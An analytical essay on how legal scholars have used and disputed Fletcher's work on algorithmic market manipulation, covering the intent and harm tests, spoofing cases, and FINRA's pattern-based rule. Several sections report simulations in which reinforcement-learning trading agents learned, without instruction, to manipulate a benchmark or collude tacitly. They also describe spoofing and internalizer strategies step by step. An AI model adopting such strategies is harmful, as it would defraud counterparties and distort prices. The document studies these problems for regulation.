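# How legal scholars have used and disputed Gina-Gail Fletcher's work on algorithmic market manipulation

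## Fletcher's case against intent as the test of manipulation

Market manipulation is trading or making statements in a way that distorts a market price and violates securities or commodities law. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices it in markets for shares and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) does so for futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In the familiar kinds of manipulation, a trader spreads a false rumor, reports fictitious trades, or corners a commodity and dictates its price. An open-market manipulator uses real trades that would each be lawful on their own, without lying or cornering the market, which makes it hard to say what the wrong consists of.

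Gina-Gail S. Fletcher, a law professor at Duke University, has written two articles on that problem. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (2018), she argued that regulators rely too heavily on the trader's intent and should have to show harm to the market. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), she concluded that the law cannot deter manipulation by trading algorithms, programs that choose and place orders without a person approving each one, while liability depends on intent. Most of the later dispute concerns the 2021 article, but the dispute is hard to follow without the earlier one, partly because the two articles make different proposals.

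### Motive, scienter and spoofing

A fund that sells a large block of natural gas futures in the last minutes of a trading day may simply want to leave the market before the contracts expire. But if the fund also holds swaps, private contracts that in this case pay more when gas closes at a lower price, it can profit by selling in a rush at a poor price, because it gains more on the swaps than it loses on the futures. Traders call this practice marking the close. Other traders see identical orders in both cases, and a regulator who goes by intent can distinguish them only by why the fund sold.

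Under US law, manipulation requires scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind. This usually means that the trader intended to distort the price. Recklessness is a lower standard of fault. A trader is reckless if they know that their trading may well distort the price and go ahead anyway, even if they do not want the price to move.

Spoofing shows how much can depend on intent. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose a contract trades at 100 and a trader wants to buy ten at 99. The trader enters that small, genuine order, then offers to sell several hundred contracts at 103, 102 and 101. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling, expect the price to fall, and sell at 99. Once the small order fills, the trader cancels the large ones.

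Michael Coscia, a futures trader, automated a scheme of this kind. According to the National Law Review, prosecutors alleged that his program placed a small order on one side of the market and then, in rapid succession, large orders on the other side at prices progressively closer to that of the small order. The program canceled the large orders as soon as the small one was filled. Coscia was convicted in the first criminal case to use the spoofing provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis.

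Traders routinely cancel orders because prices move or they change their minds, so a cancellation is not suspicious in itself. Spoofing is wrong because the trader meant to cancel from the start, and the order itself doesn't show that intent. *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (2024), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, says there are so many legitimately canceled orders that regulators must process millions of data records a day to find the ones that were never genuine.

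### Harm in the 2018 article

Spoofing involves a false signal, whereas in open-market manipulation the trades are real and the manipulator completes them. The SEC and the CFTC have treated such trades as manipulative whenever the trader had a manipulative intent at the time. Fletcher agrees that these trades can distort a market, but she objects that the agencies' theory doesn't explain how. In her view, it treats proof of a bad motive as proof of harm.

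The CFTC lost its case against the trader Don Wilson and DRW Investments on November 30, 2018. The court refused to accept the agency's intent-based theory of liability without further proof that DRW's conduct had produced an artificial price (one that does not reflect real supply and demand) or made the market less efficient. Fletcher called the opinion scathing and took it as further evidence that the agencies' theory is incomplete.

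The case is good evidence only that intent is not enough to establish manipulation. The court did not find that intent is unnecessary, and Fletcher did not claim otherwise in 2018, when she proposed that courts assess both the trader's intent and the harm the trading did.

Beyond DRW, Fletcher has three objections to the intent test, according to a summary of the article by CAIA, an association of investment professionals. First, intent is hard to prove. Careful traders leave no record, and if a regulator infers intent from the pattern and timing of trades, sophisticated traders can supply innocent explanations afterward. Second, the test catches too much. A trader who tries to move the market and fails has harmed nobody, and pursuing that trader wastes money and may interfere with ordinary trading. Third, she thinks the law should, on principle, leave people free to pursue strategies that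 are sure to lose. Elsewhere in the article, she adds that two traders may be treated differently for the same conduct, and that nobody can tell in advance which trades are forbidden.

Different treatment for the same conduct is normal wherever motive matters in law. The same blow, for example, can be an accident or an assault. The complaint about failed attempts is stronger, but if regulators must show harm, most failed attempts will go unpunished, including those by people who will try again with more money.

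Fletcher's alternative limits open-market manipulation to trades that impair the market's efficiency and integrity. Efficiency here means the market's ability to arrive at an accurate price. She names three conditions that may point to distortion: one trader dominates the market, prices swing sharply, or the market is illiquid, with so few people to trade with that a modest order can move the price. Any one of these may justify a closer look or an econometric study, but none is proof.

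Fletcher uses "integrity" to mean fairness between traders, which she defines as the absence of unjust transfers of wealth. A trader is entitled to win, but not by using trades to create conditions that improperly reduce the other side's chance of success. She calls harm to integrity a separate basis for liability, which suggests that it could be enough on its own, although her general statement of the test joins efficiency and integrity with "and."

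Fletcher's discussion of Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund that has since collapsed, illustrates the test. In February and April 2006, as CAIA retells it, Amaranth built up a large position in natural gas futures on the New York exchange NYMEX and then flooded the market with offers to sell in the final minutes of the last trading day. It sold 99% of an accumulated position in the last four minutes of the closing window, pushing down the closing price to benefit its swaps. The CFTC had text messages from the Amaranth trader Brian Hunter as evidence of intent. The agency and the court also asked what damage the selling had done, and Fletcher approves of this. In her view, the trades were wrong because they disrupted the market and exploited the traders on the other side, whatever Hunter intended.

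It is less clear that the example frees the test from motive. Amaranth sold real contracts, so in one sense the low closing price did reflect supply. The price seems artificial because we know Amaranth was selling to benefit its swap positions. A fund forced to sell the same position in the same four minutes to repay a loan would dominate the market and lower the price just as much. This did little damage to Fletcher's argument in 2018, because she kept intent as part of the test and the distressed fund would escape liability for lack of it, but the problem matters much more once the test no longer requires intent.

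### Deterrence and algorithms in the 2021 article

Fletcher's 2018 article pointed out that high-frequency traders can unintentionally magnify someone else's manipulation, because their algorithms look for momentum and trade on it. By 2021 her subject was the algorithms themselves. Early ones followed preset instructions, while newer ones learn from data and adjust to the market as they trade. The market had also suffered "mini-flash crashes," sudden local collapses in price with links to manipulation. Fletcher argues in five steps that existing law no longer deters manipulation under these conditions.

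Fletcher starts from the claim that deterrence requires certainty of punishment. On the usual economic reasoning, a manipulator who expects to gain *g* and faces a fine *F* with probability *p* is deterred only if *p* × *F* is greater than *g*. If the gain is $10 million and the chance of punishment is one in two, any fine above $20 million is enough. If the chance is one in fifty, the fine has to exceed $500 million. Regulators sometimes impose fines that large. J.P. Morgan paid $920 million in 2020 over spoofing in Treasury futures. But the CLS Blue Sky Blog post that reports this penalty also reports one of $2.5 million against the Chicago futures trader Igor Oystacher and his firm, and a growing belief that the known cases are a small fraction of the total. Large fines can make up for some uncertainty, so deterrence doesn't literally require certainty. Fletcher's underlying point still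 holds, because no realistic fine can make up for a chance of punishment close to zero.

Under current law, liability for manipulation depends on scienter. This is uncontroversial, but how much scienter the law requires is important.

Fletcher next argues that an algorithm cannot legally form scienter. However sophisticated a trading program is, the law does not recognize it as a person who can have a guilty mind. When Fletcher and Le (2022) write of holding AI accountable in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, they mean its developers and the firms that deploy it. On its own, this step settles very little, because courts can still look to the intent of the people behind the program, just as they look to the intent of a forger who uses a printing press.

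The argument therefore depends heavily on its fourth step, that the intent of the human behind the algorithm is nearly impossible to establish except in the most egregious cases. Coscia's case would be one of the exceptions. The prosecution made his design of the program part of its case, and it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a program that cancels its large orders the moment its small order fills. The design of a program that merely trades aggressively near the close, on a pattern it found in past data, is much weaker evidence of intent.

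This fourth step covers two situations. In the first, a person intends to manipulate the market, but the algorithm hides that intent and the regulator cannot prove it. In the second, a firm tells a learning system to make money, and the system arrives at a manipulative strategy that nobody at the firm had in mind, so there is no intent to find. Fletcher's language about deciphering intent fits the first situation best. Better records or more skilled investigators could make intent easier to prove there, but they would not help in the second situation.

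Fletcher concludes that the law fails to deter manipulation and also encourages people to do it by algorithm. If manipulating by hand leaves evidence and manipulating by algorithm leaves little, anyone inclined to manipulate has a reason to hide it by using an algorithm. This applies only to the first situation, since a firm that doesn't intend to manipulate has nothing to hide. Her prediction about incentives would also be hard to test, because successful concealment would keep cases out of the record. Fletcher adds that the harm may spread, because algorithmic manipulation raises the risk to the whole market as well as to the traders on the losing side. She doubts that making algorithms more transparent would be enough to fix this.

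### The remedy, and whether its parts fit together

In the abstract of the 2021 article, Fletcher calls on lawmakers to "eschew the scienter requirement" and focus on the harm the algorithm does to the market. Read literally, that is strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Michael Barr and his co-authors, who later responded to the article, say that Fletcher proposes something milder, a rebuttable presumption against inefficient trading, which the trader would have to overcome, and a mental standard lowered to recklessness.

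At face value, these seem inconsistent. Recklessness is a state of mind, and US courts often accept it as a form of scienter, so a rule that requires recklessness still requires scienter, only at a lower level. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), an earlier article on the same difficulty, Yesha Yadav discusses intent and recklessness under a single heading, and negligence and strict liability each under its own.

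Lowering the standard to recklessness would change a good deal under laws where courts demand a specific intent to distort prices, but nothing where they already accept recklessness. The standard in commodities law is disputed. Robert Houck, writing for the law firm Clifford Chance, objects to the CFTC's claim that, under a regulation it issued in 2011, recklessness is enough even when the trades were genuine and otherwise lawful. He points out that both the agency and the courts required specific intent before Dodd-Frank, and argues that Congress modeled the new provision on the main antifraud section of securities law and never meant to give the CFTC more power than the SEC has. If the CFTC is right, part of what Barr and his co-authors attribute to Fletcher was already in force for commodities ten years before she wrote.

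The most charitable way to combine the pieces is to read "scienter" in the abstract as specific intent and to rely mainly on the presumption. A regulator would show that the trading was inefficient, the trader would then have to rebut the presumption, and the remaining question of fault would be whether the trader was reckless. This would address the problem of proof, because the regulator would no longer have to reconstruct what a programmer was thinking. It would also reach some firms that did not intend to manipulate the market but knew that a learning system might, and let it trade anyway. But this reading is a reconstruction, and it is much more moderate than abandoning scienter.

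The literal version also departs from the 2018 article. There, harm was an extra hurdle for the regulator, and it made liability narrower. In the 2021 abstract harm takes the place of intent, which makes liability wider. The difference shows in how each rule would treat four kinds of trader:

| | Intent alone (the agencies' theory) | Intent and harm (Fletcher, 2018) | Harm alone (the 2021 abstract, read literally) |
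| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tries to manipulate, fails | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Tries to manipulate, succeeds | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Runs a learning system that manipulates, though nobody intended it | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Sells a large position honestly and distorts the price | Not liable | Not liable | Liable, if the distortion counts as harm |

The last two rows have the same outcome under every rule. A test of harm alone would cover the learning system, as Fletcher wants, but it would drop the intent requirement that protected the honest seller. A rebuttable presumption may be attractive because it would let the honest seller explain, though its effect would depend on which explanations a court would accept. If a trader could rebut the presumption by showing a legitimate purpose, the court would have to consider motive again, with the burden of proof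 now on the trader. A firm whose system taught itself to trade could truthfully say that its own purpose was only to make a profit.

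## Whether intent really fails when machines trade

Five years before Fletcher's article on algorithms, Yesha Yadav of Vanderbilt Law School was more pessimistic than Fletcher about fixing liability. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), Yadav argued that intent, negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and strict liability all work badly in automated markets, so replacing one with another won't solve the problem. The two also disagree about how hard it is to prove what a trader meant when a program placed the orders, a point on which Fletcher's case depends.

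### What the code gives away

Fletcher thinks algorithms hide intent, but Yadav thinks they expose it, at least for familiar kinds of manipulation. Every order leaves a record in the exchange's computers, and a regulator who sees a suspicious pattern can demand the program and read what its author designed it to do. Manipulators in older markets could make agreements in person and leave no record. Trillium Brokerage Services spoofed 46,000 times over several weeks, and the trading data showed the pattern. Yadav takes the same view of the case of Navinder Sarao, a British trader. US prosecutors charged him in 2015 with spoofing that contributed to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and rebounded.

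Yadav is much less optimistic about traders who pursue a legitimate strategy by disruptive means. A program designed to trade cheaply may do best by sending masses of orders and canceling nearly all of them, because this secures a good place in the queue. Citadel Securities once sent 65,000 orders for shares in Penn National Gaming in under a minute and canceled every one. Citadel said it had sent such orders by mistake, and regulators accepted this. By some estimates, traders cancel more than 90% of high-frequency orders. Yadav argues that the main US antifraud rule offers little protection when the overall aim is legitimate, even if the disruption is deliberate. Regulators therefore mostly pursue obvious cases, and firms that want to disrupt the market have a reason to use methods that are already common.

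This resembles Fletcher's claim that intent works only in egregious cases, but the reason is different. For Fletcher, the regulator can't find out what the trader wanted. Better investigators would help with that problem, but not in Yadav's example, where the regulator might know exactly what the trader wanted and still have no case because nobody has settled whether flooding the queue is wrong.

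Yadav also warns that the records are harder to use than they look. The research firm Nanex processed over a trillion bytes of US market data for a single day in August 2011. Even with all the data, regulators can disagree about what happened. They first traced the Flash Crash to a Kansas mutual fund's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts, and five years later the CFTC and prosecutors pointed to Sarao. The SEC settled its first fraud case against an algorithmic trading firm, Athena Capital Research, in October 2014, over trades made in 2009. Yadav concedes that the SEC may have had other priorities after the financial crisis. These cases suggest that proof is slow and expensive, which weakens deterrence, but not that it is "nearly impossible," as Fletcher claims.

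Yadav's point about reading the code applies to programs that follow preset instructions, like those in the 2016 article. A system that has learned from data may contain no instruction to cancel the large orders once the small one fills, only millions of numbers that together produce that behavior. An investigator would instead have to examine what the firm rewarded the system for, what data the firm trained it on and what the firm saw in testing.

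### Why Yadav rejects the other standards too

Yadav objects to replacing intent with negligence because even a careful firm will make errors when it has to program its algorithms in advance for a market it can't predict, and small errors can spread across connected exchanges within seconds. A lenient negligence standard would let firms trade aggressively on unchecked information, while a strict one would still miss some large harms that began with small mistakes. Under a strict standard, firms that had spent heavily on precautions might also take more risk to earn the money back. As an example of how quickly losses can grow, Yadav recounts that a faulty router at Knight Capital turned 212 orders into four million, costing the firm $460 million in about 45 minutes.

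Strict liability works best when a firm can estimate the harm it will cause. A toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be defective can set money aside for the claims. Yadav argues that a trading firm can't do this because the damage depends on how everyone else's programs react. Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to be careful. A firm with $50 million in capital loses $50 million whether it does $100 million of damage or $1 billion, so once a modest mistake is enough to ruin it, liability gives it little extra reason to avoid a reckless one.

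These objections count against Fletcher's 2021 proposal if she means to remove fault altogether. They are weaker against a rule that covers only manipulation than against one that also covers accidents. A crash can cost the market far more than the firm responsible stood to gain, whereas a manipulator usually has a profit that a court can take away. Yadav is concerned with both kinds of harm, and many of the examples are accidents.

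Yadav would instead change the structure of the market by making exchanges supervise algorithmic traders more closely and bear financial responsibility when supervision failed. Exchanges would also pay into a "Market Disruption Fund" to compensate investors. Yadav admits that traders may take more risks if others cover the losses. Fletcher still relies mainly on liability but changes what the regulator has to prove, so her proposal depends on liability being workable.

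### Misconduct that nobody intended

In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl write mainly about learning systems. Azzutti and Ringe are legal scholars, Stiehl is a computer scientist, and all three worked at the University of Hamburg. They are concerned with black boxes, systems whose decisions even their makers can't readily explain.

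Much of their argument rests on an overlap between two lines of research on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn the highest reward. Finance researchers have found that a version that uses large neural networks is among the most successful ways to build a trading system. Economists who study competition have used the same class of methods to test whether pricing programs learn to collude. Firms therefore have good commercial reasons to adopt methods that researchers suspect can lead to collusion. When such a system discovers an abusive strategy, nobody has programmed it to do so, and Azzutti and Stiehl say in their summary of the article that legal concepts such as intent and causation can then stop working. They present this as a conclusion from computational finance and from law and economics, not as an answer to Fletcher.

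The point about causation could be awkward for Fletcher, because a harm-based test still requires the regulator to show that the trading caused the harm. But a regulator can study whether a firm's orders moved the price by looking at the market, without opening the black box. The black box makes it hard to tell why the system placed those orders, which a harm-based test doesn't require the regulator to show, at least when the defendant is the firm. Proving that a particular engineer was at fault would require much more.

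In a follow-up chapter, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, describe four ways in which an AI system can come to distort a market:

- An outsider hacks or deceives it, for instance by feeding it false data.
- It malfunctions because people designed, used or supervised it badly.
- Its owners deliberately build it to manipulate.
- It teaches itself to manipulate as the best way to reach a goal, whatever its owners intended.

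Fletcher's argument doesn't depend on all of these cases. When an outsider deceives a trading system, as when a spoofer fools other firms' programs, the outsider has the guilty intent, and the intent test works as well as it does for any other fraud. Malfunctions don't support her argument either. Nobody thinks Knight Capital was manipulating the market, and the intent requirement is one reason the law can distinguish its malfunction from fraud.

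Deliberate misuse matters more, because Fletcher's prediction that manipulators will turn to algorithms is about people who have something to hide. Azzutti and colleagues support her by pointing out that many people may contribute to an AI project and that an enforcement agency has to work out what each of them did, though this is only a difficulty of proof.

Fletcher's case for replacing the intent test, rather than enforcing it better, depends heavily on whether a system can realistically teach itself to manipulate markets. In a 2022 chapter, Azzutti and colleagues called this "perhaps still most unlikely," though more than imaginary, and thought it unsettled how much human guidance a system would need. If people steer a system toward manipulation through the historical data or feedback they give it, there may still be intent to find. But the chapter also cites laboratory studies in which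 trading agents discovered manipulation without anyone intending it. In one, by Takanobu Mizuta, a genetic algorithm, which improves its strategies by a process like natural selection, learned to manipulate an artificial market.

The chapter's discussion of manipulation and collusion cites Yadav's work but not Fletcher's. On these points, it makes a separate argument that supports Fletcher's.

### An agent that learned to trade at a loss

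Barr and his co-authors, who do respond to Fletcher directly, ran an experiment of this kind for a 2021 draft of their article. Their simulated market had a benchmark, a reference price calculated from the trades that took place. Most of the participants were background traders with no stake in the benchmark. One agent, trained by reinforcement learning, also had holdings outside the market whose value depended on it. The agent's reward combined the two sources of money:

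reward = profit from trading + gain on the benchmark holdings

Suppose, for illustration, that the holdings gain $1 million for every dollar the benchmark rises. If the agent loses $30,000 by buying at high prices but pushes the benchmark up by ten cents, its holdings gain $100,000 and it comes out $70,000 ahead. In the experiment, the agent learned to trade at a loss to move the benchmark, without being told to manipulate it. It tried different ways of trading, and training reinforced the profitable ones.

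Amaranth's natural gas position had the same structure, but the simulated agent developed its strategy without anything like Hunter's text messages, which is the situation Fletcher worries about.

But the agent behaved this way only because its reward included the benchmark holdings. Without those holdings, the same trades would simply have lost $30,000, and training would have discouraged them. So the experiment doesn't show that every system rewarded for profit will learn to manipulate the market. Such a reward isn't far-fetched, though, since a bank that wants a system to maximize the value of its whole portfolio may include such holdings without any thought of manipulation.

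The result supports Fletcher's claim that a firm can set a harmful strategy in motion without intending it. But people chose the reward, and in a real firm they would probably leave a record of that choice. A regulator could ask who decided to include the holdings and whether anyone checked how the system traded while the benchmark was being calculated. If the firm had seen the losing trades in testing, understood why they happened and gone ahead anyway, that would look like recklessness. This kind of case may therefore call for a lower mental standard without showing that the law should abandon mental standards.

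### Learned collusion

The newer experiments mostly concern tacit collusion, coordination that keeps profits above the competitive level without agreement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, worked out in theory when well-informed speculators could collude, then ran simulations with reinforcement-learning systems in their place. The systems sustained collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent.

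Several traders who all know that a share is worth more than its price can gain by colluding. If they all buy heavily, the price soon rises to what the share is worth and the opportunity disappears. If they all hold back, the price reveals less of what they know and each earns more. Collusion is difficult because each would like to buy heavily while the others hold back.

Dou and colleagues find two mechanisms that can keep the traders restrained. In one, the systems learn to deter overly aggressive trading by threatening to respond in ways that make it unprofitable. In the other, the systems have similar learning biases, which lead all of them away from aggressive trading without any threat. They call the threat "artificial intelligence" and the shared bias "artificial stupidity." According to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, collusion by threat appears only when price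 efficiency and information asymmetry are not very high, while collusion by shared bias can survive when either is very high.

*The Invisible Handshake* (2025) reports collusion between a market maker, which stands ready to buy and sell, and a market taker, which trades at the prices the market maker offers. Simple learning rules led the pair to prices above the competitive level. This makes it harder to argue that only the most sophisticated systems pose a risk of collusion.

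These experiments support the idea that trading systems can do harm that nobody intended, but they are weaker evidence about the law of manipulation. The collusion that Dou and colleagues describe makes prices less efficient, which is part of what Fletcher means by harm, but the traders send no false signals and may only trade less than they could. A regulator would normally treat collusion as a matter for competition law, which has a similar difficulty because it usually requires an agreement. The shared-bias mechanism is an especially poor fit for a law based on purpose, since even the machines have no strategy of punishing anyone.

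None of this shows how often learned manipulation or collusion happens in real markets. Azzutti and colleagues urged caution about the earlier collusion experiments because those experiments used simplified markets. A real market has far more participants and variables, and a system may struggle to coordinate with rivals while pursuing its own goals. Azzutti and colleagues also expected advances in deep learning to ease these limits, which would weaken this reason for caution.

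Better systems won't remove the other differences between a simulation and a market. The experimenter decides who trades, what they know and what counts as a reward. Real traders may notice a distorted price and profit by trading against it, and exchanges may intervene. The experimenter can also calculate the competitive price and compare it with the result, whereas a regulator sees only the actual price. This difference is a problem for Fletcher's remedy as well as her diagnosis, because a regulator who has to prove harm needs some idea of what the price should have been.

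In November 2023, Fair Observer reported that there was no evidence of AI collusion in financial markets, and the 2025 studies rely on models and simulations. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because the collusion in these experiments involves no messages for an investigator to find.

### Different machines and existing rules

The chapter by Azzutti and colleagues separates three types of machine learning, which legal arguments about AI trading can treat as one. Supervised learning finds a relationship in labeled examples, such as the link between past market data and the next price movement. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns without labels, perhaps by sorting shares into groups. A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and learns from the results, so it is the natural candidate for a system that teaches itself to manipulate. When a supervised model only forecasts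 prices, a person or a conventional program places the orders, and investigators can look for intent there in the usual way.

Firms often combine these methods, so the boundaries may be hard to draw. But Azzutti and colleagues say the risk depends on the capabilities and limits of each use, and they reject one-size-fits-all regulation. Fletcher's contrast between older algorithms that follow instructions and newer ones that learn is too broad for this purpose, because intent may be easy to prove for one learning system and absent in another.

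Another argument is that existing rules are adequate, because manipulation law isn't the only law that applies. In the United States, the Market Access Rule requires firms that connect traders to exchanges to maintain reasonable controls, and Yadav acknowledges that it may cover disruptive conduct that the antifraud rule doesn't. In Europe, Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation doesn't require intent. It covers trading that gives false signals or holds a price at an abnormal level, though a trader may defend it by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. Azzutti and Stiehl add that, on paper, trading algorithms must behave in a predictable, controllable and explainable way. A firm might therefore be breaking the rules by running a system it can't explain, even if the system hasn't manipulated the market.

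Azzutti is not convinced this is enough. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* questions whether European enforcement can deter manipulation, because abuse is hard to detect in markets that span borders and self-learning systems make liability harder to assign. In a later article, Azzutti argues that the EU's AI Act places potentially better duties on providers of "high-risk" systems than MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, places on firms that use trading algorithms. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that the gap between technology and regulation is now at its widest, about a decade after the last major European reform. However, a rule's age is weak evidence of whether it works, and a general duty to control one's systems may stay effective longer than a list of banned practices.

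The more serious weakness of relying on these duties is that the penalty may be too small to deter firms. Yadav observed that firms with better information than the regulator can bargain a fraud charge down to a lesser infraction. The regulator does not have to prove intent to charge a firm with poor controls, but a firm that expects nothing worse may treat the fine as a cost of running a profitable system.

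## Harm or conduct as the new definition of manipulation

Barr and his co-authors agree with Fletcher that civil liability shouldn't depend on intent, but they call her focus on harm quite different from the rule they favor. Under their rule, a regulator would only have to show that a firm traded in a prohibited pattern, not what anyone intended or what the trading caused. They would accept lighter penalties in return for cases that are easier to prove. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent to convict someone of a crime.

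A definition of manipulation that drops intent needs another element in its place, because the existing prohibitions contain little else. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that affects a security's price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. As Fox, Glosten and Guan point out in *Manipulating Citadel* (2024), nearly every trading strategy fits the first half of that description, since buying and selling often move the price. If Congress deleted the purpose requirement, the section would prohibit a great deal of ordinary trading.

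### A rule that describes the trading

Barr and his co-authors take their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US securities brokers' self-regulatory body, which the SEC supervises. FINRA gave its reasons for wanting the rule in *Proposed Rule Change to Provide a Process for an Expedited Proceeding* (2016). In several cases, much of the manipulation came from people abroad who traded through FINRA's member firms but were outside its direct jurisdiction. FINRA and the exchanges could see the pattern almost as it happened, but the trading continued throughout the investigation, and such cases can take several years.

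The rule, in force since December 2016, describes two patterns. FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* breaks the first into four facts:

1. The trader enters several limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price or better, on one side of the market at various prices.
2. The supply of the security or the demand for it then changes.
3. The trader enters at least one order on the other side, and it fills.
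4. The trader cancels the original orders.

A spoofer who hides a small purchase behind several large offers to sell does all four. The federal spoofing offense in Dodd-Frank is built differently. It covers futures and other derivatives, while FINRA's rule covers securities, but the definitions can still be compared:

| | Federal spoofing offense | FINRA's first pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders | One bid or offer is enough | Several, at various prices |
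| Market reaction | Not required | Supply or demand changes afterward |
| Trade on the other side | Not required | Required |
| Cancellation | The trader must intend it | It must happen |
| Repetition | Not required | A "frequent pattern" |
| State of mind | Intent to cancel before the order fills | No express requirement |

FINRA dropped one element that is hard to prove and added several that anyone with the trading records can check. The second fact also avoids the problem of causation, because FINRA only has to show that supply or demand changed after the orders arrived, not that the orders caused the change.

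In the second pattern, the trader places an order between the best bid and the best offer, then trades against someone who joins at the new price. If the best bid is $10.00 and the best offer $10.10, a trader who wants to buy might offer a few shares at $10.05. When another seller matches that price, the trader buys from them and saves five cents a share. The rule covers both patterns even if the trader spreads the orders over several exchanges or works with other people, and a firm can break it by facilitating a customer's trading.

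But honest firms can do the same things. A market maker normally has offers at several prices above the market and bids at several prices below it. When someone sells to the firm, it may conclude that the price is falling, cancel its offers and enter lower ones. It may do this hundreds of times a day, so its trading could fit the first pattern as worded.

FINRA relies on its own restraint to avoid that result. In its notice announcing the rule, it said it expected to issue permanent orders to stop only in extreme circumstances, after failing to resolve the matter with the firm. It had earlier told the SEC that it would first ask repeatedly for an explanation, as the exchange operator BATS had promised to do before using a similar power. Presumably a market maker could give a good explanation and a spoofer could not. FINRA would then still consider motive when deciding whether to act, even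 though motive would not be part of the offense.

Similarly, FINRA can establish a violation without showing harm, but a permanent order must identify the significant market disruption or investor harm that is likely without the order. The hearing generally takes place within 15 days of the notice, and the decision follows within ten days of the transcript.

Lighter sanctions could still deter manipulation if they were much more likely to be imposed. But an order to stop doesn't take away the profits already made. FINRA can bring a separate disciplinary case over those profits, and Barr and his co-authors' proposal would need some penalty of that kind to answer Fletcher's concern about deterrence.

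### Definitions built on harm

In 2024 Azzutti proposed a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation for European law, citing Fletcher among others. Azzutti's references seem to mix up Fletcher's two articles, because the page number given for Fletcher's definition belongs to the 2018 article, where Fletcher added harm to intent. Azzutti also counts Barr and his co-authors as supporters of a harm-based approach, without addressing the distinction they drew.

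The other definitions that Azzutti collects differ over what the harm is. According to Azzutti, the economists Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan, in a 2008 article, would treat trading practices as illegal when they make prices inaccurate and markets illiquid. Matthijs Nelemans, also in 2008, defined manipulation by pressure on the price that no relevant information justifies. Daniel Slemmer argued in 2019 that the definition should take account of observable effects on prices.

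Azzutti expects that under a definition of this kind, traders would know more clearly where the limits are, regulators would have better tests to apply, and victims could quantify their losses when seeking compensation. Programmers could also build the limits into a trading system so that it searches for profit only among permitted strategies.

A conduct-based rule would provide that last benefit more easily. A system can count its own orders and cancellations, but harm is hard to predict, as Yadav argued about strict liability. A programmer could include an estimate of the harm, but the firm would then be following its own model, which might be wrong.

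Azzutti acknowledges serious difficulties. Legislators would have to specify which kinds of harm count and how to measure them. Under a definition like Nelemans's, a regulator might have to show that a trader lacked enough information to justify a trade, and someone would have to decide how much is enough. Regulators would also need a way to divide the harm among the traders who contributed to it.

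Dividing the harm may be the hardest of these in automated markets. Suppose one trader's buying raises a price by $4, and trend-following programs then push it up another $6. The programs bought only because the price was already rising, but the first trader's buying might have had little effect without them. A regulator could assign the first trader $4 of the rise or all $10. Regulators can use econometrics to help estimate how the price would have moved without those orders, but not to decide whether the trader should answer for other people's reactions.

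Experience with British and European rules suggests that defining manipulation by its effects won't make intent irrelevant. Lawyers call both regimes "effects based," yet according to Cornerstone Research's *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024), assessing the trader's intent is usually crucial in British spoofing investigations, as it is in American ones. An order's effect can itself depend on intent, since a large order gives a false impression of demand only if the trader doesn't want it to fill.

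### One trade under three rules

Barr and his co-authors give an example that helps distinguish the proposals. A trader buys 1,000 shares on exchanges at an average price of $55, pushing up the price, and sells them off-exchange at an average of $57, for a profit of $2,000.

The trick works because some dealers base their prices on those of the exchanges. US brokers send more than 90% of immediately tradable retail orders to internalizers, firms such as Citadel that fill the orders themselves. An internalizer takes the best price on any exchange and improves it slightly, so a trader who moves that price also moves the internalizer's.

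Fox and colleagues explain that the strategy can be profitable only because selling doesn't push the price down as fast as buying pushes it up. Dealers on exchanges worry that a buyer knows something they don't, so they raise their prices quickly, but they worry much less about retail orders that go to internalizers. In their example, a trader loses $825 by buying and selling 1,500 shares on an exchange and makes $7,050 on 15,000 shares traded with an internalizer. In a real case, the SEC alleged that a trader had made more than $26 million in two years with this kind of strategy.

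Suppose the 1,000 shares are worth $50 each throughout. The price climbs steadily from $50 to $60 while the trader buys and falls steadily from $60 to $54 while the trader sells, so the trader buys at an average of $55 and sells at an average of $57. The people who sold on the exchange received $55,000 for shares worth $50,000, so they are $5,000 better off. The internalizer paid $57,000 for the same shares and is $7,000 worse off. The trader keeps the remaining $2,000.

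An intent test seems well suited to this case, at least if a person planned the strategy. The trader bought the shares only to raise the price, and the choice of brokers might help prove that. But even full proof of the plan might not be enough to establish liability. Fox and colleagues know of no court decision that holds a strategy against internalizers illegal under the main manipulation provisions, and they find the case law on similar strategies mixed. The argument for liability would be weaker still if a learning system found the strategy without anyone intending it.

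Under Fletcher's test, the trader would probably be liable, though the extent of the harm is less clear. If 1,000 shares can move a price by a fifth, the market is illiquid, which is one of her warning signs. The price was also wrong for a few minutes. On integrity, Fletcher would probably find the trade unfair, because the trader distorted the price that the internalizer relied on.

Fox and colleagues also judge such strategies by their effects, but they disagree on both points. They see no serious unfairness, because ordinary investors are as likely to gain as to lose when the price briefly moves. They also think a distortion lasting minutes is too short to affect how companies invest or how shareholders judge managers. If the strategies became common, they would probably make prices slightly more accurate in the long run. Trading on exchanges would become cheaper, and investors who research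 companies would have more reason to do it.

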